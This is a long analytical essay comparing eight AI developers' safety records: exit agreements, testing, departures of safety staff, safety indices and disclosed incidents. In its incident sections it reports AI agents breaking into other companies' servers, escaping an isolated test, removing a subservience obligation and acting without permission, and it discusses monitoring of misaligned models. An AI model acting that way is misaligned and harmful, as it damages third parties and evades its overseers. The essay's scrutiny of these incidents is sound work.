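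Stubben and Welch's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarizes an early version of the study. It compares companies whose hotline use differed by one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average. The heavier users had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. These differences are modest, and they don't prove that hotlines caused them, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. NAVEX sells hotlines, so it had an interest in the result, though Welch says he had expected to find the opposite.

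They also found that companies with weaker governance, and those whose accounts showed signs of managed earnings, tended to use their hotlines less. This fits the possibility that bad cultures suppress reports, in which case silence counts against a company. In Constantine Cannon's *Interview with George Washington University Professor Kyle Welch* (2019), Welch pointed out how easily a company can suppress them: "You just hide the phone number."

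They also found no link between heavy use of a company's hotline and the number of reports its workers made to regulators. If good internal channels kept complaints inside a company, as the Institute's standard assumes, companies with heavy hotline use should have had fewer outside reports. Internal channels may affect leaks to newspapers differently, so this is only a mild reason to doubt the assumption.

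This research doesn't show that OpenAI's many public accounts are a sign of health, because the reports in the study went to managers, who could act on them. An AI researcher who goes to a newspaper has often already tried managers without success, as Alex Turner says happened to him at Google DeepMind. So although many internal reports can mean that people trust the system, many public accounts can mean that they've given up on it. Hotlines also handle many complaints unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as a call to one company's hotline about too few doughnuts on Donut Day.

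The closest thing to a measured disclosure probability comes from research on fraud. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients came under extra scrutiny, and frauds that had begun earlier were more likely to come out. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. Suppose, for illustration, that fraud is found at 3 in 100 companies under normal scrutiny and at 9 in 100 similar companies under extra scrutiny. Normal scrutiny then catches about a third. The paper's actual estimate is also a third, and it estimates that on average 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any year. Some fraud presumably stayed hidden even under the extra scrutiny, so the true hidden share could be higher than two thirds.

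If each problem had a one-third chance of disclosure, a silent year would be more than 400 times likelier under the good culture, with 5 problems, than under one with 20. The average chance at AI developers is probably lower than a third, and at DeepSeek it is probably lower still. The one-third figure comes from listed companies, whose auditors have a right to see the books. An earlier study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007), credited auditors with exposing 14% of cases, industry regulators with 16%, the media with 14% and employees with 19%. Auditors have little role in exposing a skipped safety test at an AI developer, and the regulators are new or absent, so disclosure depends mostly on employees and reporters. The one-third figure is also an average over many companies, while a comparison of AI developers depends on how much they differ from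 one another.

The method is more useful than the number. An event that exposes a company to outside scrutiny for reasons unrelated to its conduct would show what had been hidden there. No event in AI has met that condition as well as Andersen's collapse did. Musk's lawsuit exposed OpenAI to scrutiny, but partly because of how OpenAI had behaved, and the states are suing xAI over what Grok did. Random inspections of all eight developers would come much closer to meeting the condition.

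### Don't overcorrect

The visibility gap is a reason to doubt that OpenAI has more problems than DeepSeek, but not a reason to doubt that OpenAI used contracts that threatened departing workers' equity, or to think that doing so was less serious. How likely an event was to be disclosed matters only when someone uses the event to rank companies.

The claim that "the others probably do it too" needs evidence about the others. Nobody outside Z.ai knows what its exit agreements say. They may be harsher than OpenAI's were, or Z.ai may not have any. A reader who assumes the worst about Z.ai in order to be fair to OpenAI is accusing Z.ai without evidence.

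When a company has only a few insider accounts, dividing their number by a guessed disclosure probability gives an estimate that looks precise but depends mostly on the guess. With no accounts, the estimate is zero problems whatever the guess, which is no better. For companies with so little evidence, stating the range of guesses is more honest than publishing a corrected score.

Readers can also overcorrect by treating an incident as less serious because the developer disclosed it. OpenAI told the public that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and it deserves credit for disclosing this, because a company that gets only blame for disclosure will disclose less. But the models still broke into another company's systems, and that would have been just as serious if a reporter had discovered it.

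The same applies to AI developers whose parent companies are well known and have many opponents. Meta gets more hostile coverage than DeepSeek, and no reporter has published DeepSeek's internal chatbot rules. That doesn't make the Meta rules that Reuters obtained any less genuine or serious.

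## Ask the same question of every company

In a matched comparison, the researcher chooses a practice, writes a question about it, sets the time period, and looks for the answer at all eight companies, including those nobody has written about. Each company gets one answer to each question, however many stories there are about that company.

The question should be narrow enough to answer from a document. An example is "Between 2024 and 2026, did any agreement forbid a former worker from criticising the company?", which anyone with a copy of the agreement can answer. People would answer a broader question, such as "Does the company silence its critics?", from impressions, mostly of whichever company has been in the news. The question should specify a period because companies often change their terms just after a scandal, and comparing one company's old contracts with another's new ones would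 be unfair.

A "no" needs evidence just as a "yes" does. If a thorough search finds no safety report for a model, the answer is "no", because a report that nobody can find hasn't been published in any useful sense. Companies keep their exit agreements private, so the answer is "unknown" if nobody outside the company has seen the agreement.

The choice of questions can bring the bias back. Suppose there are 15 practices worth checking and every company fails a random 3 of them. A researcher who asks only about the 3 that OpenAI failed will find that it fails all 3, while each of the others fails 0.6 on average (3 × 3/15). OpenAI then looks five times as bad as the others, even though every company fails the same number of practices. The examples below all begin at least partly with news about OpenAI, so they are tilted against it. A fuller comparison would add questions based on other companies'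 failures, such as whether a company's written rules let its chatbot flirt with children, as Meta's did.

In its survey, the Future of Life Institute asks each company the same 34 questions. This is the closest thing to a ready-made matched comparison, but companies can skip questions and their answers are self-reported.

### Exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's agreement for departing staff barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed (Willison 2024 quotes the main passage). Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, that was probably worth millions of dollars.

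OpenAI retreated within days. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company told former employees it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. According to Quartz, OpenAI also promised to drop the clauses from its standard paperwork and release former staff from them "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

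Even if OpenAI never took anyone's equity, the threat could have kept people quiet. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post written soon afterwards, said the terms had bound hundreds of former employees, few of whom had publicly confirmed their release. Anyone still bound couldn't say so, which made it hard to tell whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

Anthropic had also used some of the same terms. In July 2024, after a public allegation, one of its co-founders acknowledged that the company had put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had started removing them on 1 June, about a week after OpenAI backed down, and it promised not to enforce old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. The co-founder said some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose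 that they had signed. A former employee replied that theirs had explicitly forbidden it, and Anthropic then confirmed that everyone was now free to disclose it.

The large difference was in what people stood to lose by refusing to sign. The co-founder said Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity. Companies usually offer severance agreements to people they dismiss or lay off, and someone who refuses to sign gives up the extra pay. Suppose one person is offered $40,000 in severance and another has $2 million in vested equity. The second has 50 times as much to lose, and has already earned it.

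Google's terms took longer to become public. In its December 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether their agreements had non-disparagement or confidentiality clauses that could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns. OpenAI and Google both chose the answer that they had such clauses, but that these limited only public disclosure, not reports to managers or regulators. Anthropic answered that it had no such restrictions. So Google had admitted to some restriction about ten months before Sofia Liguori and her colleagues at DeepMind drew attention to the lifetime ban on criticism in their contracts.

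The survey question was too broad to show whether a company banned criticism. OpenAI explained that its restrictions concerned confidential information and that it kept non-disparagement terms only where they were mutual. Google gave no explanation. The same answer could therefore describe a duty to protect trade secrets at one company and a lifelong ban on criticism at the other. Separate questions about confidentiality and non-disparagement would have distinguished the two.

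All eight companies probably impose confidentiality duties. When OpenAI (2026) announced its revised policy on raising concerns, it said that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and described this as normal in the industry. A comparison of exit agreements should leave out such duties unless a company defines "secret" broadly enough to cover a safety complaint.

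Meta took Sarah Wynn-Williams to arbitration over a non-disparagement term, so it has included one in at least one agreement. xAI's practice is less clear. It answered all 16 of the Institute's whistleblowing questions in mid-2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), but left the question about non-disparagement clauses blank in December. Devin Kim is suing xAI partly to recover equity he forfeited after being dismissed, which is different from losing equity for criticising the company.

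| Company | Banned criticism in some agreement, 2024–2026 | Banned mention of the agreement | Threatened vested equity | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mutual agreements only, it says |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, in at least one | No, it says | No such terms, it says |
| Google | Yes, in some UK contracts | Unknown | Unknown | Gone from new contracts, still in old ones |
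| Meta | Yes, in at least one | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

At least four of the eight companies, and possibly all eight, had banned criticism in some agreement. Only OpenAI is known to have threatened vested equity. Since Anthropic denies having done so, the number of companies that made this threat is between one and seven.

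In June 2024, the right entry in this table for both Anthropic and Google would have been "unknown." Someone who wrote "no" for every company without a scandal would have been shown to be wrong about Anthropic within weeks. They would probably have been wrong about Google too, but it would have taken more than two years to find out.

OpenAI still looks worse than Anthropic for the period before its retreat, because of the equity threat. It can't be ranked against the other six companies on that point. OpenAI was not the only company to ban criticism, so a reader who knows only its story will overestimate how unusual the ban was. Based on what is known about late 2026, OpenAI looks similar to Anthropic and somewhat better than Google.

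### Testing before release

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently been given just days to evaluate models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers of GPT-4 had been given six months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers now had less than a week, and quotes one who called this "reckless". The model they were testing was o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. All three articles repeat the Financial Times report, so they count as one source.

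A week is about 4% of six months, but the two figures may not be comparable. The six months seems to cover all of GPT-4's testing, while the days are how long particular testers had. If ten groups test a model for a week each, one after another, the testing takes ten weeks, although no group had more than one. Eight sources are still good evidence that the testers felt rushed.

When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures at OpenAI were so "siloed" that the employee could never tell what the company had promised or whether it had followed through. If that's typical, even a well-placed insider may know how much time one team had without knowing how long the whole process took.

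Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer explains how it built and tested a model. In *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) said this appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* noted that the launch announcement didn't mention safety. Nolan later wrote that Google published a six-page card three weeks after the release. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported that an AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

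xAI released Grok 4 that July with no safety report, an omission that Fortune (2025) covered. The Future of Life Institute had found no relevant model card for the previous version, Grok 3, either.

The story about OpenAI is a leak about how long its safety testing took, while the stories about Google and xAI are about missing documents, so the three are hard to compare directly. The public learned about OpenAI's testing time only because eight people talked, but anyone could see online that Google's model card was missing. OpenAI's case can look the worst because insiders described it, but Google may also have given its testers only days, and xAI may have given its testers no time at all. If the eight had kept quiet, OpenAI would have looked better than Google that spring, because it published a long safety report for o3.

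The matched version has two questions, one about documents and one about time. The first is easy to answer from the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 index, which lists how many pages each company had published on tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The last column below gives the grades for risk assessment that the Institute's reviewers awarded a year later.

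| Company and model | Pages on dangerous abilities, mid-2025 | Insiders' account of testing time | Risk assessment grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 Opus | 36 | Unknown | C+ |
| OpenAI, o3 | 16 | Days for some testers | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8, after a late start | Unknown | C+ |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | 1, with no figures | Unknown | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 3 | None found | Unknown | D- |
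| DeepSeek, R1 | None | Unknown | F |
| Z.ai, GLM-4 | None | Unknown | F |
| Alibaba | Not in the July 2025 index | Unknown | F |

Page counts are a crude measure, since a long report can describe weak tests, and the Anthropic and OpenAI reports each cover two models. But the differences are large enough to be informative. A company that publishes 16 pages of results gives outsiders more to criticise than one that publishes nothing.

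Only one company has an entry for testing time. The Institute tried to fill this gap in its December 2025 survey by asking for the longest period that any outside tester had continuous access to a model before release. OpenAI answered more than two weeks for GPT-5, and Google answered more than three weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google added that its testers had continued after the launch, so some of their time may have come too late to affect the release. Because the question covers only the longest access, a company that gave one group three weeks and five others two days would give the same answer as one that gave all six three weeks.

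OpenAI therefore looks better than Google and xAI on published reports for 2025, but nobody can rank the companies on testing time. The leak is still good evidence about OpenAI, because it compares the company with its own past.

By 2026 the gap between OpenAI's and Google's documentation had narrowed. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists cards for Gemini 3 Pro, last updated on 18 November 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, last updated on 19 February 2026. These dates don't prove that Google published every card on time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all got a C+ for risk assessment, though the Institute named OpenAI the leader in that area for its broad set of tests and use of outside testers.

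xAI had also published more. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) says the company tests for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, and adds several layers of safeguards at the critical steps. The Institute's reviewers were not impressed. They found no test results on whether Grok could speed up AI research, and no procedure that linked a failed threshold to a decision about release.

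In the 2026 survey, companies' answers about outside testing differed more than the grades of the top three might suggest. Meta named eight organisations that had helped test its model, while Z.ai said it had commissioned no independent tests for dangerous capabilities before release. OpenAI named many testers but said, as it had in 2025, that outside safety tests finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company. This delay is a weakness because the break-in at Hugging Face began in an internal test. Outsiders know about the delay because OpenAI answered a survey question.

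The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems became too dangerous, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. Someone who followed only OpenAI would have seen this as another OpenAI scandal rather than a failing several companies shared.

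### Departures of safety staff

OpenAI has the longest list of public departures by people who worked on safety, with at least five in just under two and a half years. Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike and Gretchen Krueger left in May 2024. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that researchers who worked on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week in February 2026, warning of risks. David Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026.

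The comparison changes a little when departures are counted over the same period. In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each lost at least one safety researcher, and Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety at xAI, announced his departure. By that count, OpenAI looks similar to the other two. But the reasons were not all alike, since Ba thanked Elon Musk and made no public complaint about safety.

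A fair comparison needs departure rates: the number who left divided by the number who could have left. For OpenAI in May 2024, Goldman reported that "many dozens" of employees were still working on AI safety after the three departures. If that means between 36 and 100 people, the departure rate was between 3% (3 of 103) and 8% (3 of 39).

xAI's rate comes out much higher. Three safety leads reportedly announced that they were leaving in the weeks before the image scandal of winter 2025–26, and one report put the safety team at about six people in late 2025. If the six included the three who left, xAI lost half its team. If the six were those who remained, it lost a third. Either way, xAI's rate was at least four times OpenAI's, although each company lost three people.

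This reversal is uncertain. The three departures from xAI come from a weak source, and The Washington Post's sources counted only two or three people working on serious harms, which would make the rate 100% or more. In a team that small, one departure more or fewer changes the rate by about 17 percentage points or more. The comparison also covers bursts of departures almost two years apart.

The calculation can't be done for the other companies because the numbers are missing. The Institute asked every company how many technical staff worked mainly on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have known departures, listed their teams but not their sizes. Z.ai, which has no known departures, was the only company to give a figure. It reported 20 to 30 in December 2025 and more than 10 in July 2026. This may not reflect a real drop, because the earlier figure covered three teams, including one that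 did general post-training work, and the later one covered a single "Safety Center".

| Company | Known public departures of safety staff | Size of safety staff | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Three in May 2024, at least two since | "Many dozens" in May 2024 | About 3–8% for May 2024 |
| Anthropic | At least one in February 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI | Three leads in winter 2025–26, then Ba | Perhaps six in late 2025 | Perhaps 33–50% for that winter |
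| Z.ai | Unknown | More than 10 in July 2026 | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Total headcount is no substitute for the size of the safety staff when comparing departure rates. If we count one departure each from OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026, Anthropic lost 0.19 safety researchers per thousand employees, using its September headcount of 5,300. OpenAI lost 0.22 per thousand if it had 4,500 employees and 0.13 if it had 8,000. Which company has the higher rate depends on which OpenAI headcount is more accurate, and a second departure from either company would change the comparison more than the choice of headcount does.

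Public resignations are also a small and unusual share of departures. Suppose OpenAI had 60 people working on safety throughout the period. Five public departures in under two and a half years would be about two a year, or a little over 3% of the group. If ordinary turnover were 10% a year, six people would leave annually without anything being wrong, and most would never post about it. The list of names therefore mainly measures how many people chose to leave in public. Contracts, money and press interest affect that choice, so dividing by staff numbers doesn't remove the visibility gap.

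The count also depends on what qualifies as a departure. Google is moving DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team to another department, which adds 90 departures if leaving the AI unit qualifies and none if a person has to leave the company. Alex Turner and Sofia Liguori both left DeepMind mainly over military contracts, so whether to include them depends on whether the researcher sorts people by job or by reason for leaving.

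Nobody can rank OpenAI against its rivals on departures of safety staff. OpenAI has the most named departures, but it does better than xAI in the one rough comparison of rates, and there isn't enough information to compare it with Anthropic or Google. A ranking would require each company to publish how many people worked on safety at the start of a year, how many of them left during it, and how many moved to other work. Until then, a researcher could list the people named on each company's safety papers from one year and check where they were working a year later. That would include people who left quietly, but it would miss companies that publish little and staff who aren't named on papers.

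## Check the comparison against evidence that does not come from insiders

Every insider account depends on a worker's decision to talk. An outside grader can instead read what each company publishes, send them all the same questions and test their products. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is the broadest such attempt. It ranks OpenAI, which has the longest list of insider complaints, second out of nine companies.

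### How the index works

The index has 37 indicators in six domains. The Institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey emailed to the companies in April. Seven experts in AI research and governance then gave each company a letter grade in each domain they reviewed. They chose their own weights for the indicators and graded against a fixed standard instead of ranking the companies against one another. The Institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each domain and then across the six domains.

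| Company | Overall score | Current harms | Governance | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D- | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | C- | D- | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | F | D- | No |
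| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

The scores are more useful than the overall letter grades. The Institute gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+.

Small gaps in the scores mean little. Not every reviewer graded every domain. If four people graded a domain and one of them changed a company's grade by a full letter, the domain score would change by 0.25 and the overall score by about 0.04. The 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba is therefore noise. OpenAI's 0.27 lead over Google DeepMind is more reliable, because OpenAI's score in a single domain would have to fall by about 1.6 points, such as from a B+ to a C-, to close it.

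At least one indicator also reflects the Institute's own opinions. Companies get credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by the Institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company that declines to sign may simply disagree with the statement. But this is one of 37 indicators, so it can't explain much of the spread in the scores.

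### Can OpenAI be second and still have a bad culture?

It can, partly because second place isn't very good. OpenAI's score is roughly a C, and no company did better than a C+.

The index and the insiders also mostly describe different things. Reviewers praised the breadth of OpenAI's testing, while Jan Leike and David Robinson complained about haste and how little weight safety carried in decisions. A company can run many tests and still rush the decisions that follow. The reviewers saw some of this problem in OpenAI's published documents, which let its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advises on whether a model is safe enough. The Institute recommended removing that power. It also acknowledges that an index built on documented practices may undervalue safety culture.

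The index isn't fully independent of the insider record either. The Institute's staff used investigative journalism to find practices that companies hadn't disclosed, and the governance findings mention Ryan Beiermeister's firing from OpenAI. So publicity about OpenAI had probably already lowered its score.

One way to test this is to leave out the governance domain, which includes the whistleblowing indicators. The other five domains average about 2.6 for Anthropic, 2.3 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google DeepMind. The order stays the same, and OpenAI's score hardly changes. Its second place therefore doesn't depend on how reviewers treated its critics' stories, but might still depend on how much the company discloses about everything else.

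### The companies that didn't answer

The four companies that didn't answer the survey have the four lowest scores. They average 0.58, compared with 1.83 for the five that answered. If answering were unrelated to the scores, the chance of those four ranking lowest would be 1 in 126.

This could mean that companies with little safety work to describe don't bother to reply, or that companies lose marks for good work they never mentioned. The Institute says it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice because companies control what they disclose. Some of the penalty for not replying is deliberate, since taking part in the survey is one of the indicators.

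Answering doesn't guarantee a good score. Z.ai replied and finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba, which didn't reply. Both got an F for risk assessment, but Z.ai's is better founded because the company itself reported a lack of independent testing, while Alibaba's rests more on what reviewers couldn't find.

If Alibaba's risk assessment, safety framework, governance and preparation for extreme risks were all secretly as good as OpenAI's, the gap between the two companies would shrink from about 1.4 points to 0.3, with the published letter grades converted to numbers. More than three-quarters of OpenAI's lead therefore comes from domains in which a company could be doing good work that nobody outside has seen.

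That is an extreme assumption, and it wouldn't rescue every low grade:

| Grade | Would it survive if undisclosed practice were better than assumed? |
|---|---|
| Low marks for information sharing at xAI, DeepSeek and the others | Yes. Undisclosed work can't count as disclosure |
| xAI's F for current harms | Probably. Anyone could see the images Grok made |
| Z.ai's F for risk assessment | Mostly. It partly reflects the company's own answer |
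| Alibaba's and DeepSeek's F for risk assessment | Not necessarily. "Unknown" would be fairer for tests they may have run privately |
| Low governance grades at DeepSeek and Z.ai | Not necessarily. Reviewers disagreed about what the lack of evidence meant |

The domain on current harms depends least on what companies choose to disclose. Four of its nine indicators are benchmarks, standard sets of test questions that outsiders can put to a model. Z.ai and Alibaba both get a C- in this domain, just behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well ahead of Meta. These two Chinese companies look much closer to the American leaders when graders can test the product than when they have to rely on company disclosures. The pattern doesn't hold for DeepSeek, the third Chinese company, which gets a D-.

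The visibility gap affects this domain too, because one of its indicators covers major safety incidents. Reviewers marked OpenAI and Google DeepMind down over lawsuits that blame chatbots for suicides, and they cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. American courts make such cases very public. A panel that reads mostly English might never hear about a similar complaint from a family in China.

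The Institute tried to reduce this kind of bias by giving reviewers a guide to Chinese law in each domain. That may have helped the Chinese companies, since reviewers said the companies' ratings largely reflected China's regulations rather than their own safety leadership.

### A second rating

SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates companies' safety frameworks, but its ratings are a poor check on the index because the Institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and evidence. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, is more independent. It scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power, risks and the use of their models.

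In the index's December 2025 edition, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18 and xAI 14. Z.ai wasn't included. Among the eight companies in both indexes, Anthropic ranks first in each. OpenAI and Google are close together behind it, in opposite orders in the two indexes, and xAI is far behind in both.

DeepSeek's rank differs the most between the two indexes. Of the eight developers, it comes seventh in the Institute's index and fourth in Stanford's, where it is only three points behind OpenAI. DeepSeek publishes a good deal about how it builds its models but very little about how it governs itself, so an outsider who calls it "secretive" should specify what it is secretive about.

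The Stanford index measures openness, so it can't show whether OpenAI is safer than Google. A company could describe a reckless training process in full detail and still score well.

### OpenAI's incident reports

OpenAI has disclosed a lot about its own failures. In September 2026 it published the first six cases under a new framework for reporting misbehaviour by its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that one agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems.

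By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) noted that OpenAI had rated two of the new cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

A company has little reason to invent embarrassing stories about itself, so these reports are strong evidence that the events occurred. They are much weaker evidence of how OpenAI compares with anyone else. A company can publish only the cases it notices, and it then chooses which of those to publish. On average:

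**cases published = cases that occurred × chance of noticing × chance of publishing**

Suppose OpenAI notices 60% of its agents' misbehaviour and publishes 80% of what it notices. Its 19 published cases would then imply that about 40 occurred. If a rival also had 40 cases but noticed 20% of them and published 5% of what it noticed, we would expect it to publish 0.4 cases. If the rival monitored its agents better, it would be safer but would also publish more cases.

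Rivals published much less in this form over the same months:

| Company | Known misbehaviour by its AI, disclosed between July and October 2026 | Who told the public first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 published cases by mid-October | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Break-ins at other companies; several lapses described in a risk report | Anthropic |
| Google | Break-ins at three companies | The Wall Street Journal |
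| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai | Unknown | Not applicable |

The table can't be turned into a ranking because its rows use different units. One break-in at three companies could be counted as one case or three, and a lapse in a risk report may not involve an agent doing anything wrong. "Unknown" also doesn't mean that nothing happened. The Institute's reviewers mention an earlier incident in which an Alibaba system acted without permission, and they credit the company with handling it properly.

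Google's case shows how much coverage can depend on disclosure. In May 2026, Irregular, a security firm, was testing Gemini models in an exercise meant to be cut off from the internet. The models got online and broke into three companies' servers. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) says that the firm had apparently set up the test wrongly and that Gemini reportedly took no information. Google confirmed the story only after The Wall Street Journal published it in September. TechSpot added in the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) that Google "kept it quiet for months".

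On these facts, Google's incident looks less serious than OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, because an outside contractor made the mistake and the models seem to have taken nothing. Google's delay of about four months isn't unique, since some of OpenAI's cases also took months to come out. But OpenAI eventually published its own cases, while Google didn't disclose its incident before a newspaper reported it.

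The index did not account for either company's break-ins, because the public learned about them after its June deadline. If reviewers had responded to OpenAI's break-ins by cutting its grade for current harms from a C to zero, its overall score would have fallen to about 1.9, just below Google DeepMind's. To be fair, they would also have had to reconsider Google's grade.

### California sues OpenAI

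California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state accuses the company of endangering the public by building AI without adequate safeguards and calls the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable. These are allegations, and the lawsuit doesn't add a second incident to OpenAI's record.

OpenAI might not have been able to keep the break-in secret, because Hugging Face had its own reasons to speak. But other companies' lawyers could conclude that publishing a detailed account of a failure gives a state something to sue over.

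The case could also produce better evidence about safety than Elon Musk's lawsuit did, because California's claims are about safeguards. If the case gets far enough, the state's lawyers can ask for test plans, warnings and the names of the people who approved the experiment. Outsiders would then know even more about how OpenAI tests its models, but would still have nothing similar for Google.

### What evaluators found inside Anthropic

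An outside evaluator with access to a company's internal material can check whether the public version is accurate. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, has done this at several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. The study covered the same month at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part.

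This is close to a matched comparison, but only for companies that agreed to join. The four participants are also the top four in the Institute's index. Companies that answer surveys also tend to give evaluators access, so the different kinds of outside evidence are scarce for the same companies. If a survey, a transparency score and an evaluator's report all contain little favorable evidence about xAI, they may reflect the same refusal to share information.

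METR has looked at Anthropic repeatedly. In August 2026 Anthropic published the second edition of its risk report, which assesses whether its own models could cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, says the report is 186 pages long and notes that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developer didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch dangerous requests.

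Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains other admissions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists a full-scale training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour, and an instance in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. An outsider couldn't have discovered either from the finished product. Either would probably have caused a scandal if leaked, but they drew less attention in a long technical document.

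In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version of the report for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards or its training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

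The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

So undisclosed practice can be worse than outsiders assume, even at the company with the best grade for sharing information. This is only one case, and the review was fairly light because the reviewers relied only on the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Still, the finding is a reason not to give companies that disclose little the benefit of the doubt. Companies also have more reason to withhold failures than successes.

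The finding would not put Anthropic behind OpenAI in the index. Internal monitoring is one of four indicators in the existential safety domain, where Anthropic got a D+. Even if reviewers had given Anthropic zero for the whole domain, its overall score would have been about 2.4, still higher than OpenAI's. OpenAI's monitoring might also look worse to someone with the same access.

METR got much more access for two assessments it published on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's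 judgement.

METR negotiated the right to say whether redactions mattered to its conclusions, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly how much is missing. If a company had left the same passages out of its own report without saying so, the report would have looked complete.

In the second assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its review of the previous edition, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers February 2026, METR didn't think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

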